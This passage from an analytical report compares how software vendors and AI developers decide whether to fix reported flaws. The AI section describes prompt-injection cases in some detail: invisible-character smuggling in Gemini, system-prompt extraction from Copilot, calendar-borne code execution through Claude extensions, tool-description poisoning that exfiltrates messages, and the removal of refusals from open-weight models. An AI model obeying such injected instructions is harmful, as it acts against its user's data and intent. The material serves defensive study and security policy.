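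Outsiders can easily check some of these reasons, such as whether support for a product has ended, but usually only the vendor knows what a fix would cost.

### Microsoft's rule for Windows

Microsoft has a written rule for deciding which flaws to fix. It released a draft in June 2018 and the first full version that September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers and customers to know in advance which kinds it intended to fix.

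The current *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* applies only to up-to-date, supported versions of the operating system. Microsoft considers whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If the flaw meets both criteria, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for the next version of Windows. Microsoft may therefore decline to fix a flaw and later remove it in an ordinary product update, without describing the change as a security fix.

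To answer the first question, Microsoft lists ten security boundaries. One separates users of the same computer, and another separates virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. Components not on the list don't count as boundaries, and Microsoft names some that people often mistake for them. For example, it doesn't promise to keep an administrator out of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, because administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall updates.

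Microsoft intends to fix flaws in security features that are meant to fully stop a particular threat, but it makes no such promise for "defence-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder despite known limitations.

| Part of Windows | What it is for | Security update for a bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| User boundary | Keeps one user out of another's data | Yes |
| BitLocker | Keeps data on the disk secret while the computer is off | Yes |
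| User Account Control | Asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes | Not by default |
| Mark of the Web | Labels files from the internet so that Windows can treat them more cautiously | Not by default |

Microsoft argues that getting past a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or has to trick somebody. This argument is good when the other flaw is hard to find, but weaker when tricking somebody is enough, since criminals do that by email every day.

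Microsoft's bug bounties still cover many of these features, so the company may pay someone for reporting a bypass that it doesn't plan to fix with a security update. It can learn from the report when it designs the next version.

Microsoft has published severity ratings with examples. If an attacker can take a server offline with a small amount of data, Microsoft may rate the flaw "Important". If the attacker has to keep connections open to maintain the attack, the rating drops to "Moderate". These distinctions are fairly easy to apply because they depend on what the attacker has to do.

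Neither question covers whether attackers are already using the flaw. Microsoft can still consider this, because it allows exceptions and reserves the right to act on its own assessment of the risk. It seems to have done so in September 2024 for a flaw that let attackers use altered shortcut files to get around Mark of the Web. The oldest suspicious sample was six years old. AhnLab's *Bypassing Mark of the Web (MoTW) via Windows Shortcuts (LNK)* notes that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 September, and that the security company Rapid7 covered it in its analysis of that month's Microsoft updates.

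Microsoft also writes the list of boundaries and can change it. In October 2024 it added a boundary that protects especially sensitive code and data from the rest of Windows, and in earlier revisions it added to the list of things that are not boundaries. A flaw can therefore start or stop qualifying under the rule even though an attacker can do exactly the same things with it. A published list still helps researchers, who can look up a component before spending months on it and quote the list if Microsoft departs from it.

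### The shortcut flaw

A Windows shortcut is a file that opens another file or program. It can also contain a command for that program to carry out, so a shortcut that looks like a document can install malware. Users can check the command in the shortcut's Properties window, but until 2025 this window showed only the first 260 characters of a command that could be tens of thousands of characters long. Attackers filled those 260 characters with blank space and put the harmful part after them.

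The security company Trend Micro found nearly 1,000 shortcut files that used this trick, in campaigns dating back to 2017. Trend Micro's *ZDI-CAN-25373* links them to 11 state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, and to criminals. Nearly 70% of the campaigns aimed mainly at espionage and information theft, and over 20% at financial gain. Trend Micro could count only the files it recovered, so the true number is probably higher. The company also sells products that detect such files, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

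Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a bug bounty that passes reports on to vendors. ZDI reported a flaw involving Windows LNK files to Microsoft on 20 September 2024. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft decided within a week that the flaw didn't meet its bar for a fix. ZDI sent more information in November, but Microsoft confirmed its decision on 3 March 2025. ZDI published an advisory on 18 March.

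Microsoft declined to fix the flaw partly because the victim has to open the shortcut, and Windows displays a warning if the file came from the internet. Microsoft also told a reporter that users don't typically inspect a file's properties and that its Defender security software can recognise the trick, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability*. The company said it would consider a change in a feature release, as its criteria prescribe for flaws that don't qualify for a security update.

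The decision fits the written rule well. The hidden command runs with the victim's permissions, so it doesn't cross the boundary between users or reach the kernel. In Microsoft's *Dubious security vulnerability* (2025), a Windows engineer made a similar argument about a different report. The finder had shown that a shortcut could install malware if the user trusted its source and ignored the warning. The engineer called this social engineering, meaning the attacker deceives a person rather than exploiting a technical flaw. One reader objected that people who see a warning on every download learn to click through it.

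The engineer's argument is less convincing for the flaw that ZDI reported, because Windows gave the user incomplete information. Unlike someone who takes a risk by ignoring a warning, a user who inspects the command and sees nothing wrong has done what a careful user should do.

The company behind 0patch, a service that sells unofficial patches for Windows, took months to see this difference. It first thought users could find the hidden command by scrolling, so it agreed with Microsoft and didn't write a patch. 0patch's *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* (2025) describes how the company looked again that autumn and realised that Windows was cutting off the rest of the command. If patching specialists can misread a published report, a vendor's analysts probably can too, particularly if they have many others to review.

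#### Two scores for one flaw

ZDI gave the flaw a CVE identifier in August 2025, five months after publishing it. MITRE's record, *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists severity scores of 7.0 out of 10 (high) from ZDI and 3.3 (low) from CISA.

The scorers disagreed mainly about what harm to attribute to the flaw. ZDI scored it 7.0, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which makes sense if the flaw is responsible for everything the hidden command does. CISA scored it 3.3, with only a low impact on integrity, which makes sense if the flaw is just a misleading window and the user's decision to open the file causes the rest. Microsoft's decision looks reasonable by CISA's score but careless by ZDI's. More technical detail wouldn't have settled which score was right, because the two organisations probably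 agreed about how the trick works.

Whether a vendor fixes a flaw depends a lot on what the user has to do for an attack to work. STAR Labs' *Windows Shell Link Processing* (2026) describes another flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts, which exposed sensitive information over a network without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it even though nobody was known to have exploited it and a forecasting system put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 0.9%.

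| | Hidden commands | Information leak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-9491 | CVE-2026-25185 |
| Does the victim have to open something? | Yes | No |
| Severity score | 7.0 (ZDI) or 3.3 (CISA) | 5.3 |
| Known attacks | Since 2017 | None |
| Microsoft's response | Declined, then changed the Properties window | Official fix |

Microsoft's rule ranks the leak above the hidden commands because an outsider on the network could get information without anyone's help. A rule based on likely harm would probably have reversed that order. Microsoft's approach makes decisions more predictable, but the company may leave a weakness that spies use while it repairs one that nobody has used.

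#### What the change achieved

In September and October 2025, hackers used the flaw against diplomats in Hungary, Belgium and other European countries. They sent emails about real diplomatic meetings, and the shortcuts installed software that gave the hackers remote access. *UNC6384 Weaponizes ZDI-CAN-25373 Vulnerability to Deploy PlugX*, by the security company Arctic Wolf, attributes the attacks to a group with links to China. Arctic Wolf stresses that the group adopted the flaw within six months of its publication. But other groups had used the trick for about eight years, so this one may have learned it from them rather than from ZDI's advisory.

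Microsoft came under pressure to act after Arctic Wolf's report. On 1 November it published guidance repeating its position, in which it wrote that it "does not consider this a vulnerability". By then it had changed Windows to show the whole command, though the exact date is unclear. The company behind 0patch first dated the change to November, then corrected this to June, with a gradual rollout. In a note in the CVE record, CISA dates the change to the October updates for one version of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025, and adds that a newer version of Windows 11 also included it.

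Arctic Wolf's report came out at the end of October, so if any of the earlier dates is right, the report probably didn't cause the change. ZDI's advisory in March could have prompted it, or Microsoft could have been carrying out its plan to consider the matter for a feature release. Microsoft announced no security fix, so customers had no particular reason to check whether their computers had the new window. According to 0patch, Windows Server 2016, 2019 and 2022 didn't get it.

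The new window probably prevents few attacks. If 1,000 people receive a malicious shortcut that they would otherwise open, 2% check its properties, and half of those recognise the command as dangerous, the change protects 10 people. The real proportions are unknown, but Microsoft had argued that users rarely look. Even users who look must read a very long command in a field that shows one short line at a time.

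The unofficial patch is more aggressive. If a user opens a shortcut whose command is longer than 260 characters, the patch cuts off the rest and displays a warning. Its makers, who sell the patch, say this would stop all the malicious shortcuts Trend Micro found. It could also break legitimate shortcuts, because some programs may create long ones, and attackers could respond by writing shorter commands. The makers acknowledge both problems but think it is worth disrupting the attacks that people have actually seen.

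These two repairs help explain why people disagreed about how hard the flaw was to fix. Techzine's *EU diplomats targeted by Chinese attackers via Windows exploit* reports that a Trend Micro researcher had called a solution "incredibly difficult". Showing the full command proved feasible within months. Stopping people from opening malicious shortcuts is much harder, because running commands is part of what shortcuts are for.

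The change to the Properties window fixed one trick with shortcuts, but others in the same class still work. In February 2026, the researcher Wietze Beukema demonstrated four more, including ways to display one program and run another, as longform.social's *Four new reasons why Windows LNK files cannot be trusted* (2026) reports. Microsoft again replied that the user has to open the file and that no security boundary is crossed, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify*.

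### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. An accountant might use one to update a spreadsheet every month, and many companies depend on macros written years ago. Attackers also use macros to install malware. For many years, Office disabled macros in suspicious documents but offered a button to turn them on, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it.

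Microsoft treated macros as a feature, and there was no faulty line of code to correct. A macro that deletes files for an attacker uses the same functions as one that tidies up an accountant's folders. Blocking macros would stop the attacks but also disrupt customers who use macros legitimately. AI developers face a similar problem when a safety classifier blocks harmless requests.

In 2022, after years of attacks that used macros, Microsoft began blocking them by default in Office files from the internet and removed the button that let users enable them with one click. Companies can still allow macros from sources they trust. This is a compromise between leaving the feature alone and removing it. People who need macros must do some extra work, and everyone else is protected without having to decide anything.

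Microsoft's block on Office macros from the internet relies on a label called Mark of the Web to identify where a file came from. Under its criteria, Microsoft doesn't promise a security update when someone finds a way around that label. One of its most important protections for Office users therefore depends on a feature that it repairs only at its discretion. Its September 2024 fix for a bypass suggests that it will make exceptions when attackers are using one.

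Attackers responded to the block by moving to other file types, including shortcuts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 21,098 malicious shortcuts in 2023 and 68,392 in 2024. The increase is consistent with attackers replacing macros but doesn't prove it, because the figures start after the block and a company's count can also rise when it collects more files. Spies had been using misleading shortcuts since at least 2017, so the block can't explain all of the attacks that use them.

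A vendor that counts only macro attacks will overstate the benefit of the block, because attackers switch to other methods. If macro attacks fell by 1,000 a month and attacks with other files rose by 600, the block would have prevented at most 400 attacks a month. That could still be worthwhile, especially if the new methods are less reliable or easier for security software to catch.

### Spectre

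Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, is a weakness in the design of modern processors. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the result.

Suppose a program checks whether a request is within the limits of a list before reading an entry. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then makes an invalid one. The processor predicts that it is valid and briefly reads data outside the list, which might be part of a password. When the check fails, the processor discards the data, but the work it did has changed what is in the cache, a small store of recently used memory. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from the main memory, so the attacker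 can work out the secret by timing later reads.

Attacks that exploit speculative execution clearly cross security boundaries. One of the ten boundaries on Microsoft's list, for instance, is meant to stop one virtual machine from reading another's data. But speculative execution makes processors much faster, and turning it off completely to prevent these attacks would have slowed down computers everywhere. Manufacturers also could not replace all the chips that people were already using.

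Manufacturers and software companies settled for partial mitigations. They stopped processors from guessing at particularly risky points, cleared some of the stored data used for those guesses when the processor switched between programs, and made web browsers' clocks less precise. Many of these measures slow the computer down. If a measure cuts each server's output by 5%, a company that needed 100 servers needs 106 to do the same work (100 ÷ 0.95, rounded up).

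Researchers then found new variants, often by getting the processor to make a different kind of guess that the existing mitigations didn't cover. Each variant led to more mitigations, some of which slowed computers down further. Spectre is therefore probably the closest match in software and hardware security to a persistent class of jailbreaks. The weakness comes from a feature that makes the product valuable, so engineers can restrict that feature but can't simply remove it.

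Leaving the underlying design in place seems to have been tolerable so far. Researchers have demonstrated Spectre many times, but well-documented criminal attacks are rare. An attacker usually needs to be running code on the victim's machine already. The attack also takes considerable skill and may reveal only small pieces of data, and most criminals have easier options. The rarity of documented attacks isn't conclusive, because reading memory through the cache leaves few traces, and a spy agency could use Spectre without ever being noticed.

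The risk also varies between users. A cloud company runs programs from customers who don't trust each other on the same machine, so it has good reason to accept mitigations that slow its servers. Somebody who runs only trusted programs on a computer with no outside users faces much less risk. Mitigations that can be turned on or off let each of them choose their own trade-off between speed and security, instead of the vendor choosing one setting for everyone.

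### Memory-safety bugs in Android

Much of Android, Google's operating system for phones, is written in C and C++, programming languages that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. For example, a program might go past the end of a list or use memory it has already released. An attacker can sometimes use such mistakes, called memory-safety bugs, to take control of the program. For decades, these bugs were among the most common causes of serious flaws in large software products.

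Google patched the individual memory bugs it knew about in Android, but programmers then introduced new ones by making the same sorts of mistake. Preventing the whole class of bugs required a different programming language, such as Rust, which checks most uses of memory before a program can run and rejects code that breaks its rules. Rewriting all of Android would have been extremely expensive and would have introduced other mistakes.

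Google mostly left Android's old code alone and wrote more of the new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell substantially over the following years, even though Android still contained a lot of C and C++.

The number of memory-safety bugs in a program can fall without engineers finding them any faster, if programmers stop adding new ones. Suppose the old code contains 1,000 undiscovered bugs, and engineers find and remove a fifth of the total each year. If programmers also add 200 a year, the total stays at 1,000. If the new code adds none, only 328 are left after five years (1,000 × 0.8^5), even though engineers remove fewer bugs over that time (672 instead of 1,000).

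In practice, programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks where they need to. The bugs that survive for years may also be the hardest to find. Switching languages also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw, such as a program showing private data to the wrong user because its access rules are wrong.

Google could remove the source of the weakness from new code without making Android much less useful, since phone owners don't care which language the software is written in. Processor makers, by contrast, would have had to give up speed that customers wanted. Office was in between, because many people never use macros but some businesses rely on them.

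### When leaving a flaw was tolerable

The harm done by leaving a flaw unfixed depends on how many attacks a realistic fix would have prevented, after allowing for attackers who switch to another method. The number of attacks that use the flaw is a poor measure of this. Spies used the shortcut flaw for at least eight years, but the repair Microsoft eventually chose would probably have stopped only a small share of their attacks. By this standard, Microsoft's refusal to change the Properties window may have done little harm, while its decision to keep the button that made macros easy to enable probably did much more. That button gave attackers a simple way into ordinary offices, which Microsoft later closed by changing the default.

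Vendors could more easily justify leaving a flaw when attackers needed rare skills or access, as with Spectre, and when the people at risk could protect themselves. It was also easier to justify if the vendor was addressing the source of the weakness. Old C++ code in Android was less of a problem once the amount of C++ code grew more slowly, because each repair then reduced the number of remaining bugs.

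Waiting did more harm when an attack was easy to repeat and worked on people with no security training. Vendors' reasoning sometimes made this worse. Microsoft correctly argued that the shortcut flaw requires the victim to open a file, but attackers are very good at persuading people to do that. A requirement that attackers can meet with a convincing email shouldn't lower a flaw's severity rating as much as one that takes them months to meet.

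These cases are famous, so they aren't a representative sample. ZDI's advisory attracted attention because spies had been using the flaw, and Spectre because it affected so many computers. A vendor may decline to fix hundreds of flaws that no attacker ever uses, and few people will hear about them. Successful repairs such as Android's are also more likely to become well known than expensive ones that achieved nothing. Estimating how often flaws that vendors decline to fix lead to serious harm would require a complete list of the reports a vendor had turned down, including those their finders never published.

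## AI weaknesses that developers leave in place

Developers often reject jailbreak reports under scope rules written in advance, so they seldom have to explain why they rejected a particular report. Explanations are easier to find for reports about assistants that read a user's messages or run programs on a user's computer, though these reports mostly concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The developers' arguments resemble the ones Microsoft made about Windows shortcuts, but some are weaker for assistants because an assistant can act on text that its user has never seen.

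### Invisible text in Gemini

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported that Google's Gemini assistant reads text written in special characters that don't appear on screen. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote under the name vict0ni, describes hiding such text in a calendar invitation. The victim's calendar showed an ordinary meeting, but Gemini named a false organiser and gave a link the attacker had chosen. This worked even if the victim never accepted the invitation.

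Google replied that it would take no action, and FireTail then published its findings, according to Cyber Security News. Google's reason, quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, was that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". This argument has some merit, since an attacker can also lie about the organiser in visible text. But the recipient can judge a visible lie, whereas hidden text makes the user's own assistant present the false details. Users could catch the trick by comparing Gemini's summary with the calendar, but they use an assistant to avoid checking the calendar themselves.

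Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that three of the six assistants FireTail tested, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, blocked the attack. They appear to delete the characters it uses before the model reads them. Rewording a message is usually an easy way around a fixed filter, but this filter only has to recognise a known set of characters, regardless of the wording. It would also affect little legitimate text. A few emojis, such as the flags of Scotland and Wales, use the same characters, but a developer could make an exception for them.

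Deleting one set of characters still fixes only one instance of the problem. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested a related trick that hides an instruction in a harmless-looking emoji. It worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. FireTail has built a way to detect hidden characters, so it benefits if customers worry about them. But Google disputed only how much the behaviour matters, not whether it occurs.

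### Copilot reports with no second victim

In January 2026, Microsoft and security engineer John Russell disagreed publicly about four findings in the Copilot assistant. The security firm TecnetOne describes them. Two were prompt injections that revealed Copilot's system prompt. The third let users get around a ban on uploading certain file types by first converting the files to plain text. The fourth let users run commands inside the isolated computer environment that Copilot uses for its own work.

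Microsoft judged all four to be out of scope. According to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), it can do so because an attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only information that needs little protection. Each reason seems to fit at least one of Russell's findings. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, also holds that revealing a system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself but becomes one if the prompt contains secrets or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules.

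Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. This suggests that Microsoft could block them, but not that leaving them unblocked puts anyone at risk. His point about indirect injection is stronger. If a document written by a stranger can make Copilot reveal its instructions, another document might make it do something worse. An analyst who judges only the harmless result in the demonstration could miss that risk.

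Microsoft does repair injections that expose a customer's data. In the same month it patched Reprompt, an attack that stole personal information after the victim clicked a single link, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another data-theft flaw, which the security company Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August. Both fixes match the rules of the Copilot bounty, in which Microsoft asks for a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers". Under these rules, the finder has to turn a weakness into a working theft before the company will treat it as urgent.

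Microsoft has also acted against a less obvious harm, in which no data left users' accounts. Some companies were already hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it might recommend the company later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft added mitigations to Copilot and was still extending them in February.

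### What a user approves

Claude Desktop extensions connect Claude, Anthropic's model, to programs on the user's computer. They don't run in a sandbox (an isolated area with limited access), so they can do almost anything the user can. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes a test in which a calendar event contained instructions to download and run code. When the user asked Claude, in vague terms, to check recent events and deal with them, Claude passed the instructions to an extension that runs code, and the code ran.

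Anthropic decided not to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which extensions to run and give them permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the user must have installed the tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts.

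That detail weakens LayerX's headline claims. LayerX, which sells browser security, calls the attack "zero-click" and scored its severity itself, at the maximum of 10.0. The victim clicks nothing during the attack, but according to Anthropic, earlier clicks made it possible. LayerX also says over 10,000 users were affected. Probably only some of them had connected a calendar, installed an extension that runs code and turned off the prompts.

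Anthropic's argument is reasonable for Claude's ordinary mistakes. Someone who lets a model run code without asking first has accepted that it will sometimes run the wrong code. But it is much less clear that they have agreed to let anyone who can send them a calendar invitation choose the code.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that approving tools can do little to protect users. It built a hostile tool that looked like a source of random facts. The tool later changed the description it gave the model, so that the user's assistant sent months of WhatsApp messages to an attacker. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that the user never had to approve the malicious tool, because its description made the assistant misuse a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

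Asking the user to approve each action works better, as long as the request shows exactly what will happen and the user still reads it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The user would see a hostile request about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and most people would probably have stopped reading by then.

### Who should check the input

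The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. In one of its modes, an application starts a tool by running a command on the computer where the application is running. An outsider who can change that command can run any command they choose on that computer.

OX Security reported a remote code execution vulnerability to Anthropic as a flaw in the design of the Model Context Protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* gives OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 exposed servers. Downloads include repeated installations, and not every server lets outsiders influence the command that is run, so neither number shows how many systems an attacker could take over.

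Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that this is the only word Anthropic has put on record. The rest of its reported position comes from its critic, OX, including the claim that application developers are responsible for checking what goes into the command. Anthropic may therefore have had better reasons than the ones OX reports.

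The behaviour is clearly intended, because an application can't start a local tool without running a command. Application developers are also better placed than Anthropic to check the input, since they know where each command comes from, but many of them didn't check it. OX's research led to more than ten CVE identifiers rated high or critical, in products such as LiteLLM, LangFlow and the programming tool Windsurf. If 1,000 teams build on a shared component and 95% of them handle it safely, 50 products are still unsafe, and users usually can't tell which ones.

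It is fair to make customers responsible for a weakness if they know about it and can do something about it. A software team that has read a clear warning meets that condition, but the people who install the team's product don't, and they may never have heard of MCP. Anthropic could have kept the feature but made its standard toolkit accept only commands on an approved list by default, with an option for developers to turn the restriction off, much as Microsoft did with Office macros.

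| Report | Developer's stated reason | What changed later | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text in Gemini (2025) | The attack is only social engineering | A related trick still worked in January 2026 | FireTail's demonstration |
| Four Copilot findings (2026) | They cross no security boundary | Microsoft closed the cases, but patched separate data-theft flaws | Russell's demonstration |
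| Claude Desktop extensions (2026) | The user installed the tools and gave permission | The flaw was still open when LayerX published | LayerX's demonstration |
| MCP's way of starting tools (2026) | The behaviour is "expected" | Anthropic reportedly added a warning to its documentation | OX's demonstrations, and flaws in more than ten products |

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone will try it. Prompt injection in general seems to be spreading. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and those in May made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and the injections it detected didn't necessarily succeed in stealing anything.

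### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Even a developer that wanted to remove prompt injection completely probably couldn't. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared it with an older problem, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types an instruction into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own instructions separately from the data, so that the database never treats the data as an instruction.

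A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's request, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

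OpenAI reached much the same conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI still defended against the attacks it found. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The attacking model could try a prompt injection in a simulation, read the agent's private reasoning and improve the injection before using it. In one test, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

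A company can fix much of a class of weaknesses even if it accepts that it will never fix all of it. Developers have good reason not to promise complete protection against a weakness that all language models share, but they shouldn't reject a particular report just because the weakness is shared, especially if competitors block the same attack or the developer could limit the damage without changing the model.

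More recent figures suggest that training helps but does not stop every attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 tests, a model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside material. If every attempt had the remaining 2.87% chance of success, and attempts were independent, an attacker who planted 24 hostile documents would have about an even chance of at least one success. With 100 documents, the chance would be about 95%. The real rate may differ if attackers' methods differ from those OpenAI tested, and the attacker also has to get the agent to read the documents.

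### Limiting what an agent can do

David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the system can do afterwards. Ordinary program code should enforce these limits, because the wording of an email can't change what such code allows. He favours a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads material from somebody, its permissions drop to the level that person should have. For example, after reading a stranger's email, an assistant couldn't use any tool that the user wouldn't let a stranger use.

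This rule would have stopped LayerX's attack, since an outsider who sends a calendar invitation has no right to run code on the recipient's computer. The developer wouldn't need to recognise the hostile text. But the rule also prevents some useful work, such as paying invoices, where an agent has to read emails from outsiders and send money. A company could let the agent pay only known suppliers, up to £1,000 a day. A successful injection might still misdirect a payment, but the company would lose no more than that each day until somebody noticed.

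Willison also describes a particularly dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the text that cause it to send them the private data. Under Meta's similar "rule of two", an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

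These rules are easy to apply at the design stage, but they don't cover everything. An agent with no private data can still post something damaging if it reads hostile text and has permission to publish. Many of the tasks people most want to delegate also require an agent with all three properties. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

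Limits can also fail where one part of a system passes work to another. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents that handle bug reports for software projects at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Together the two steps revealed secrets, though neither was dangerous alone.

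Anthropic paid Meged for his findings and patched each one. He says each patch worked but also showed him where to look next, and that in the final round he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. He thinks paying for one bypass at a time can lead a company to consider the problem solved while the underlying weakness remains. Google called its own repair an "Update to the Trust Model", which he considers more accurate. Meged's company sells automated security testing, but he also gives Anthropic credit for its fixes.

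OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever an inbox requires. Both reduce what an attacker can gain. OpenAI also asks users to check each confirmation request carefully, but frequent requests make users less attentive. Developers can make the safer options the default, so that users who never read the advice still benefit.

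David C also recommends recording what the system does, including failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Open-weight models

All these developers could later act on a report they had declined, because they run the service or can issue an update. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, gives up most of that choice. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer and copy it for others. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, concludes that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

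The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants a model to help with an attack has good reason to keep the old one. They can also remove its safeguards by training it on new examples, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so they may not need a jailbreak. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that people can download models with their refusals already removed, along with tools for removing refusals from other models. Developers can't monitor how people use any of these models.

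A developer of open-weight models has to make its main decision before release. It should assume that someone will remove the refusal training, and test what the model can do without it. A good score for refusing harmful requests is little evidence that a model is safe if users can remove the refusals. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for tiers of evaluation, based on a model's capabilities, to determine whether the developer can release it safely or must add protections first. According to *Beyond the Binary*, developers have no commonly adopted standard for this.

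Developers can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions early research on filtering certain content out of training data. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. But an attacker might supply the missing documents or train the model on them. Filtering also works poorly for hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

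Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. Rudzicz, Pelrine and colleagues point out that open weights allow more open research and testing. Researchers can keep a permanent copy to reproduce flaws, and businesses can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Giving up these benefits is easiest to justify when a model could add substantially to what attackers can already do.

Some measures are still possible after a developer releases an open model. Most businesses get open models from a hosting platform or run them on a large cloud service, and Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous models could cover both. A cloud company can also add its own classifier to a model and update the classifier when someone reports a jailbreak. These measures would make a dangerous model less convenient for most people to use, but wouldn't affect someone who already has a copy and a powerful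 enough computer.

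## Who is told about a jailbreak, and when

A developer can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so a warning may be the most useful thing it can offer after someone finds a jailbreak. Developers of hosted models can do more, but they also have to decide whom to warn and how much to reveal. Whoever finds the jailbreak has to make the same decisions, and often knows about it first. In software, finders usually wait to publish until the vendor has a fix or an agreed period ends, but with a persistent class of jailbreaks, the vendor may only ever have a partial fix.

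### What each audience can do with a warning

A warning can reveal that a weakness exists, describe its class, or explain the full technique. How much detail people need depends on what they can do about the problem.

| Audience | What it can do | Detail it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the safeguards | Full technique, with examples |
| Rival developers | Test and repair their own models | Full technique |
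| Governments | Test safeguards and assess the danger to the public | Class and severity for officials, full technique for testers |
| Business customers | Limit what their own systems can do, or switch models | Class and affected models |
| The public | Judge developers' claims about safety | That the weakness exists, and what the developer has done about it |

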